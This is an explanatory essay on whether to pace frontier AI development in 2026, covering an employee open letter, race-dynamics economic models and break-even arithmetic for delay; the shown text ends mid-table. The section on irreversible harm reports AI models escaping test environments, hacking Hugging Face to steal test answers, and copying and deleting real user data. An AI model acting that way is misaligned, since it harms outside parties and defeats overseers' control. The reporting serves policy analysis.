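# Pacing AI development and the risk of premature regulation

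## What is in dispute, and what pacing means

Pacing AI development means deliberately influencing when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. It can involve slowing the work, spacing it out or, at the strictest, pausing it. Some researchers, company heads and lawmakers want governments to prepare for pacing, and a growing number want it to begin, because they think advanced AI could kill people on a mass scale or permanently escape human control. Others expect early or rigid rules to fail, to entrench the companies and officials in power at the time, and to lead to deaths and slower growth by holding back useful technology. Some of these sceptics also take the catastrophic risks seriously.

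### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its one request is that the US government back an international effort to create technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier is the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, with little human work. The signers reason that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need more time. They add that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

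The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI staff, 191 from Google staff and 62 from Meta staff. By 2 August the list had 1,324 signatures, according to *Open letters about AI development* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who also noted that Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had signed.

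The signers are a small share of each company's workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post on the reaction, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a rough calculation, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10 percent of Anthropic, 3 percent of OpenAI and 2 percent of Google DeepMind had signed. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. So the letter is good evidence of what the people who run frontier research think, but weak evidence of ordinary employees' opinions, since those who didn't sign may have disagreed, not seen it, or preferred to keep quiet.

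OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI progress might someday become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work on tools for doing so. Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems take over the design of their successors. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

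The signers want the means to slow down, but they are not asking anyone to slow down now. That headline makes the common mistake of confusing the two. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". They want the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that he did not yet think the current pace was dangerous.

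The letter's timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

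In September, Amodei went beyond asking for the option to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, though Hassabis thought parts of the plan needed more work. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the proposal fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow. As of December 2026, people disagree about whether to create the means to slow AI development and, separately, about whether to use them.

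### Pause, pacing, safety rules and safety funding

Much of the public argument runs together four policies that a person can support or oppose one at a time.

A *pause* is a temporary halt to improving the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made the idea famous with an open letter in 2023. Its page of open letters also includes a 2025 statement that goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Such a ban would have no end date, and the conditions for lifting it might never be met. Amodei, who now campaigns for a slowdown, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), are that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he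 believes safe development is possible.

A pause is the extreme case of *pacing*. Under most versions of pacing, companies keep training models and capabilities keep rising, but more slowly or in steps. In Amodei's September essay, companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. (To align a model is to make its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.) OpenAI's leaders instead want companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). One possible measure for these limits is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

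*Safety regulation that leaves speed alone* requires developers to take certain precautions but doesn't limit how fast they go while taking them. Three of the five elements in Amodei's outline for a federal law are safety rules in this sense: risk assessments, testing with audits, and outside evaluators working inside the company. The other two are a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves and a general pacing of the frontier. In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies to set up an agreed pacing framework at once, and described coordinated pacing as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their call suggests that they, too, saw pacing as something their own safety laws did not control.

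The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the approach as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

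The line between safety rules and pacing rules is blurred in practice. Mowshowitz would require any company that fails a safety test to stop training frontier models until it passes. This rule sets no speed limit, but it could stop a careless developer for months. The two kinds of rule differ in how they treat a developer that passes every test. A pure safety rule lets that developer proceed immediately, while a pacing rule may still make it wait, because the limit applies to the rate of progress itself or to the field as a whole.

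*Funding safety work* needs no rule. A company moves researchers and computing power from making models more capable to making them more reliable, or a donor pays outside researchers to work on reliability. Grace Atwood of Anthropic redefined slowing down in roughly this way in her comment on the letter, as shifting effort toward safety research without reducing the overall pace of research. Mowshowitz thinks companies would benefit commercially from this. It is the least controversial of the four policies and the easiest to abandon under pressure, since nothing holds a company to it.

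All four can also be planned before anyone acts on them. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta who signed the letter, called pacing "heavy-handed" and potentially extreme and said it might never be necessary, but she still wanted governments to have it ready.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem behind this dispute in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily because few firms, workers and customers depend on it, but nobody knows then which of its effects will matter. By the time the bad effects are clear, jobs, habits, investments and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of cars, whose worst problem, according to an early British royal commission, was the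 dust they raised from untarred roads.

Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. It doesn't settle the argument over AI, because people who want early action can cite the difficulty of changing course later, and people who want to wait can cite how little is known early on. The dilemma also applies to regulation. Soon after a law passes, the agency that enforces it, compliance staff and the firms that have paid to comply all have reasons to keep it as it is. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct easily.

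Amodei's change of mind closely follows the first half of the dilemma. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models, in his view, have enough of the relevant faults to be worth studying, and an extra year or two would be very valuable. The argument is plausible, though it comes from the head of a company with a strong position to protect. With cars, decades passed between the first clear evidence of harm and the time when cities could no longer do without them. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, there might be very little time between knowing enough to write a good rule and being too late to apply it.

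Writers on law and technology use a similar phrase, "the pacing problem", for something different, the tendency of law to fall behind the technology it governs. Gary Marchant and colleagues spread the term with a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, illustrates the same gap with a character from *The Lord of the Rings*, a wise tree that needs a day to say hello while an army cuts down its forest.

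The "pacing problem" is that law moves too slowly to keep up with technology. *Pacing the Frontier* proposes controlling the speed of the technology. Someone can be convinced that law lags badly and still oppose slowing AI, preferring quicker agencies, voluntary standards, or courts that deal with harms as they arise. From here on, "pacing" on its own refers to the speed of AI development.

### Two ways to be wrong

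Governments can make two kinds of mistake here, and the losses differ in kind as well as in size.

| Mistake | How it happens | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too early or wrongly | Governments bind developers before anyone knows enough to aim the rules well, or slow only the developers within their reach | Medical treatments and income that would have come sooner; competition, if the rules suit established firms; a lead over rivals who do not slow; the freedom to replace a bad rule |
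| Acting too late | Governments wait for proof of danger, and capabilities pass the point at which safeguards work | At worst, lives on a mass scale or human control itself; short of that, the time to prepare, and the chance to write a considered rule instead of an improvised one |

The people harmed by acting too early are hard to identify. Nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived three years earlier, although Amodei comes close when he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Acting too late may leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Many people therefore consider it the worse error, but that depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much a given rule would reduce the risk. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who finds the letter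 much too mild, says estimates range from 2 percent to above 90 percent. He argues that if engineers disagreed this much about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

A government can also make both mistakes at once if it prepares nothing, then panics and adopts a bad rule when it is too late for a good one. Several signers gave this as their reason for signing. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, believes that pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather see it researched in advance than thrown together in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, objects that many slowdown proposals concentrate control of AI. He wants people to start work early on mechanisms that avoid this.

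However, preparation carries its own risk, since a government that builds a way to slow AI development might not hold back from using it. Some opponents go further and regard any groundwork for an international agreement as a step toward tyranny, according to Mowshowitz. Among the letter's other critics, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait for American companies, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the signers' companies "could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter's point about competitive pressure is a reply to Sinofsky, but its only answer to Catalini is the hope that an international effort would include China.

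### Where the camps overlap

The people worried about catastrophe are often the same people who worry about bad regulation. The Decoder, a news site, noted that the signers disagree among themselves, and their comments show this. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding oversight of frontier AI now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted, because he opposes regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, and distrusts what governments might do with the technology.

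Companies are divided too. Days before OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appeared without its signature. OpenAI signed that letter later, alongside Nvidia and Amazon. The two commitments are in tension because widely copied models are harder to slow down, though they do not strictly conflict. Zhao, of Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of the "doom" in rival companies' talk about AI.

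Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is perhaps the clearest case. He is a prominent sceptic of AI regulation who has argued against writing rules before the harms are well understood, but he signed. He said he did not know whether or when slowing AI down might be necessary, but that having no plan for how to do it would be "negligent". His position is consistent, because someone who distrusts hasty rules has good reason to want emergency rules drafted calmly.

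The same combination appears among the debate's funders. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a major supporter of work to prevent an AI catastrophe. It also funds efforts to speed up scientific progress and economic growth, partly by removing rules it considers harmful.

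## The case for acting before the harm is visible

People who want governments to act early on AI argue from four premises.

1. The worst harm may be irreversible, so nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
2. AI capabilities may rise faster than legislatures can pass laws.
3. AI companies bear only part of the risk they create, so competition pushes them to go faster than is best for everyone.
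4. The institutions that could test or restrain advanced AI take years to build.

Proponents of early regulation conclude that governments should act before a catastrophe happens. This conclusion depends on three premises together. If the harm were reversible, governments could learn from the first disaster, as they did with aircraft. If companies had to pay for all the damage they risked, they would have their own reasons to slow down. And if a government could set up a competent agency in a month, it could wait much longer for proof.

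### Irreversible harm and the accidents of 2026

Human extinction and a permanent loss of control are irreversible. People disagree about whether AI could realistically cause either, and about whether smaller accidents would come first and give enough warning. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks that anyone who accepts even some of these scenarios as realistic should say how they would respond to them. Otherwise, he says, they are planning to die in the cases where humanity can survive only by slowing down.

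An engineered pandemic is the easiest case to picture, since it doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, point out that AI models can already design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. A software company can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers can use that model, but defenders have no equally quick remedy for a new virus.

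The accidents of 2026 were much smaller. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI called "unprecedented", led to new calls for curbs on AI. The day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI said it had suspended an unreleased model in a separate case, after the model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

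Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model got into a security company's database. Another copied a real company's user data and deleted records. A third stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its own testing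 in August.

Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, treats the accidents at both companies mainly as containment failures, in which established security practice still determines the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes properly isolated test environments would have prevented its four cases. But it admits its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic recreated the worst case in a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

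The accidents suggest that developers can't yet predict from their tests how a model will behave. They are weak evidence that AI will cause irreversible harm, because the damage was limited. They also give some support to the case for waiting, since visible and survivable harm came before any catastrophe. If that pattern holds, governments will have earlier accidents to learn from, but nobody knows whether it will hold for much more capable models.

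### Capabilities and the speed of lawmaking

In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, while AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. Tests meant to challenge models for years now last only months, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2026). Even researchers who only describe the technology have trouble keeping up, as the leaders of the International AI Safety Report, an annual scientific review, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer.

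Some of the clearest measurements concern hacking. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models have beaten the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. While testing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the rating for models that can break into many well-defended systems without human help.

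The gap between technology and law would widen further if AI began to speed up its own development. Fist and Khan collect evidence that this is close. Altman has said OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In one Anthropic experiment, AI models and two human researchers each had several days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, and the humans improved it by 23 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, made a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and Khan also list factors that could prevent a sudden acceleration, including shortages of computing power and diminishing returns to research.

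Progress across many tests has been steadier than these results suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. The top score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. Epoch's data show one clear speed-up, in 2024, and no further one up to August 2026. In separate work, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported little sign that models learn from experience when they play a complex board game repeatedly.

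Some people saw Anthropic's Mythos models as a break in the trend. Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and unreleased models and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment. METR does not accept such claims easily. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff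 survey in a risk report and for counting a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

Epoch's linear trend and METR's doubling can both be right, because Epoch tracks the best models from all companies, whereas METR studied unreleased models at one company, on tasks with clear goals. Together they suggest that progress has accelerated moderately at one leading developer but is not yet a runaway process.

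The argument about lawmaking doesn't depend on acceleration, though. At 14 points a year, a bill that takes two years to pass would govern models about 28 points ahead of those its drafters knew. That is roughly the gap on Epoch's index between the original GPT-4 and the best model of December 2025. But sceptics can cite the same figure, because a detailed rule written today would go out of date just as quickly.

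### Why companies may go faster than is best for everyone

A company that builds a dangerous AI model puts other people's lives at risk as well as its own business. Economists call the risk to others an externality, and they predict that companies will do too much of any activity that creates a large one. Two economic models from 2026 show how competition can make this worse.

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Whoever deploys first is the leader and takes most of the prize. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both sides suffer the same catastrophe. Their expected payoffs are:

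Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, D is the cost of catastrophe to each side, and I is the leader's investment. A player goes first when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels. A player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), and a larger catastrophe does not deter the race.

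Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the winner takes everything, the investment is 1, the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each rival will deploy once the AI is worth 1.1. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth 12.2, when the expected gain first covers the risk to itself. A planner who cared about both sides would wait until 23.3. If each side would lose 1,000 instead, those last two figures rise to about 112 and 223, but the rivals still deploy at 1.1. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

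Things get worse when a player thinks its AI is safer than its rival's, because going first then gains it an extra D multiplied by the difference in safety. The players most afraid of catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. This result is uncomfortable for companies founded on the idea that careful people should reach the frontier first.

This argument assumes that if one side holds back, its rival will deploy at once, and just as dangerously. Under that assumption, restraint doesn't improve safety. Carlsmith shows how the choice changes without it. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if you build superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither of you rushes. If your rival is rushing, rushing too is the better choice. If your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may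 not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable as long as each player expects it from the other. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable before a race starts, but he models a race already under way. If both are right, an agreement is easier to reach early, before each side assumes that the other is about to deploy. Carlsmith adds that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever anyone else does.

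The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how fast companies race instead of when they deploy. Three companies each decide how much of their compute (chips, data centers and electricity) to spend on making models more capable. Research speeds up as models improve. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, and the earlier a company finishes, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. Each racing company will accept one more month of delay only if

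v ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)p

where v is the reduction in total hazard that the month brings, N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. (Gan writes v and p as V and π, which mean something else in Tan's equations.) Under a common rule that binds all of them, the condition is just v ≥ r. A company acting alone counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, which turns r into Nr. It can also take the prize from its rivals, which adds the other term. With Gan's numbers, a racing company demands a reduction of 8.3 percent a month before it will wait, 33 times what the companies would require together.

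| Gan's scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Months to reach AI better than top human experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The same companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves much less. If that company alone adopts the slowest pace, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. Gan also applies the model to the voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September. Because the accord sets no limit on speed, it doesn't slow the race. Even if it led every company to devote five times as much of its compute to safety, they would race faster, which would undo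 part of the gain.

These percentages describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. When he starts from a 25 percent risk, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The pace he calls coordinated is nearly a pause, since it leaves almost no compute for capability research. It is also the best pace for the companies' own profits. He leaves out their customers, who lose by waiting, and everyone else who would die in a catastrophe.

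The result depends most on the assumption that an extra month of safety research makes later models safer. If it doesn't, delay only prolongs the exposure to danger, and even companies acting together would choose not to slow down. The claim that competition makes companies go too fast is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much too fast, because it requires only that companies don't bear all the harm they cause and that extra time can make models safer.

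### Institutions that take years to build

AISI is the best evidence of how long it takes to build a capable institution. The British government set it up in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. It still had an accident of its own in August 2026, and in October it was describing the work that remained to secure its test environment. A government that started from nothing after a disaster would face the same problems with less time to solve them.

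Amodei's June essay explains why Anthropic, which worried about AI early on, didn't ask for a regulator in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew then exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, he writes, so the company supported rules requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He now considers the risks plain enough to justify an authority like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He worries that policymakers' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology.

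But institutions can also start with the wrong idea of the problem. Amodei says this has happened more than once with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest dangers turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law, so governments should probably build expertise and legal authority early and leave the detailed requirements until later.

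Governments sometimes build institutions quickly. Carlsmith cites the Second World War, when the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people, to show what governments can do once they take a threat seriously. Governments can move money and people quickly in an emergency, but reliable tests for AI models may take longer because researchers have to invent many of them first.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's proposal follows from these premises but is more modest than a slowdown. He wants governments and companies to "build the brakes", meaning to gain the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He thinks people in an ideally coordinated world would use the brakes for at least a few years, even after accounting for the benefits lost by waiting. He is less sure about using them in the real world, but he considers the ability to slow down worth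 having whether or not anyone uses it.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about rules within a single country. One of the basic jobs of a state is to solve problems that private firms can't. If a company's product could kill everyone, he argues, the company should have to make a case for its safety at least as detailed as the one required for a nuclear plant or an airliner, and a neutral third party should certify it. But there is no government to enforce such a rule between countries, and he doubts that creating one would be wise. He sees some leverage in the supply of advanced chips, which come from a few firms.

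Unlike some advocates of slowing down, Carlsmith discusses at length how it could go wrong. International controls could concentrate power over AI in very few hands. A careful country could fall behind an authoritarian one. A clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or hold back progress that later arrives all at once. He favors standards that apply at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet them, over a single pause, and he wants safety research to continue throughout.

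His caution makes the proposal more persuasive, but it also weakens the idea that preparing has almost no downside. Unused emergency powers may do little harm in a single country with courts and elections, but an international system strong enough to stop a determined government would concentrate power as soon as it was built.

### Opposition to each actual bill

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) complained that writers who believe AI could cause mass deaths, and who favour narrow laws to prevent it, keep opposing the narrow laws that legislators actually propose. He named Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, all of whom he admires. The bills they opposed were California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's signature when he wrote.

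Salib reports their reasons fairly. Frazier objected that the RAISE Act's fines could be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous. Frazier also argued that the state's attorney general lacked the resources to enforce the law well and that there might not be enough independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein made similar points about SB 1047 and added that one state's attitude to risk should not govern a national industry. All three preferred a single federal standard.

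Salib answered that most of these objections would apply to any law. Every statute contains some vague terms, and every regulator has a limited budget. Both bills covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, and let those companies choose their own precautions. He argued that rejecting the bills made sense only if a better law was likely to follow, and he saw no sign of one in Congress. He added that a single state law could not create a patchwork of conflicting rules, though more of them might.

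Events since then have supported both sides. Congress has still not passed a safety law for frontier AI, which supports Salib's doubts about waiting for one. But California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws requiring AI companies to be more open about safety by early 2026, so the worry about a patchwork of state laws is less hypothetical. The main dispute is about what happens after a flawed law passes. Salib points out that Congress could still override bad state laws. His opponents have less reason to support an imperfect bill if they expect it to stay in force.

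### Laws written in a panic

Several signers of the July letter feared that an unprepared government would pass a bad law in a panic. Fist and Khan expect the same if AI progress suddenly becomes much faster, and they cite a recent proposal to ban AI data centers as an example. A ban would slow AI research, but it would also deny new computing power to medicine, business and everything else people use AI for.

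No AI disaster led to the proposal, and Amodei sees public hostility to data centers mostly as an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. The example therefore shows that a blunt measure can attract support when people are anxious and see no better option, but it is weaker evidence of what a legislature would do after a catastrophe.

The summer's accidents were a small test of whether accidents lead to panic laws, and they did not lead to one. Company employees asked for tools to slow down, and the federal government settled for voluntary commitments. Tan's model suggests that even a serious but survivable disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. Governments that fail to prepare may therefore end up with no binding rule, which people worried about catastrophe should fear at least as much as a bad rule.

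Fist and Khan propose that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous and set thresholds for them. It would then give companies incentives to move people and computing power from that research to safety work or to applying existing AI. Someone who expects no acceleration would give up little by accepting this, since they would expect companies never to reach the thresholds. But the agreement depends on the thresholds staying where they were set, and a frightened legislature could quickly lower them.

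## What a delay costs: weighing lost benefits against lower risk

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the daily figure to argue that waiting for advanced AI isn't safe either. If AI could prevent many of these deaths, a year's delay would mean that many people die who could have been saved. Delay would also lower incomes. If AI adds one percentage point to yearly economic growth from the day it arrives, a one-year delay would leave people about 1 percent poorer in every later year than they would otherwise have been.

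Nobody knows how large the benefits of AI will be, but we can still work out how much safer a delay must make AI to justify the lost benefits.

### A break-even rule for a one-year delay

Take a delay of one year, count only people who are alive now, and assume that a catastrophe would kill all of them. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives now
- d, the amount by which a year's delay lowers that chance
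- m, the share of people who die in an ordinary year
- s, the share of those deaths that AI would prevent

If AI arrives now, the expected share of people still alive at the end of the year is (1 − p)(1 − m + ms). If it arrives a year later, some people die while waiting and the rest face a smaller risk, so the expected share who survive both is (1 − m)(1 − p + d). The delay saves more lives than it costs if the second expression is larger, which means

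d > ms(1 − p) / (1 − m)

Since m is below 1 percent, dividing by 1 − m changes almost nothing, and the rule is roughly

d > m × s × (1 − p)

The last factor is there because AI can save people only if it doesn't kill them first.

With 62 million deaths a year among about 8.3 billion people, the annual death rate m is 0.75 percent. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and AI would prevent every death (s = 1). The delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.0075 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 19.4 percent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths (s = 0.1), the break-even cut is 0.06 points.

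That is a low bar for someone who thinks the risk is large, but it rises sharply as the estimated risk falls. If the risk is 1 percent and s = 1, a year's delay has to remove about three quarters of it to be worthwhile, and if the risk is 0.5 percent, no delay can be worth it. Two people can therefore agree about how much safety research achieves in a year and still disagree about whether to delay.

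Delaying AI by a year also delays the trials of new treatments by a year. People then go without those treatments for a full year in which the treatments would have prevented deaths, even if that year is decades away. The length of trials therefore doesn't justify a low s. A low s could be justified if AI will never cure most of what kills people, if ordinary research would soon find the same cures, or if today's models could do much of the work while companies hold back more capable ones.

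The rule counts every death equally, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and a catastrophe would kill children too. It gives no weight to people who haven't been born. It also leaves out higher incomes and better health for survivors, catastrophes that kill only some people, and catastrophes that leave everyone alive under permanent domination. Other dangers, such as pandemics and wars, are left out too, though safe AI might help prevent them. Finally, the rule assumes that the delay goes as planned, that existing AI services aren't lost, and that there is no chance to learn about new harms along the way.

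### Bostrom's case for speed and a late pause

Bostrom asks a similar question but counts years of life instead of lives. His earlier work helped persuade many people to prioritize reducing the risk of human extinction, so his sympathy for speed surprised them. In this paper he considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

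He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that if it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people a longer life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the probability that it goes badly. This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

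Those limits matter less than they seem to, because few people who want to slow AI down want to give it up forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a ban with no end date, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. His next model is more useful. It lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting pays as long as the risk is falling, in a year, by more than

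m₀(1 − p) − m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. This is almost the break-even rule with s = 1. The best waiting times come out as follows.

| Yearly progress on safety | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
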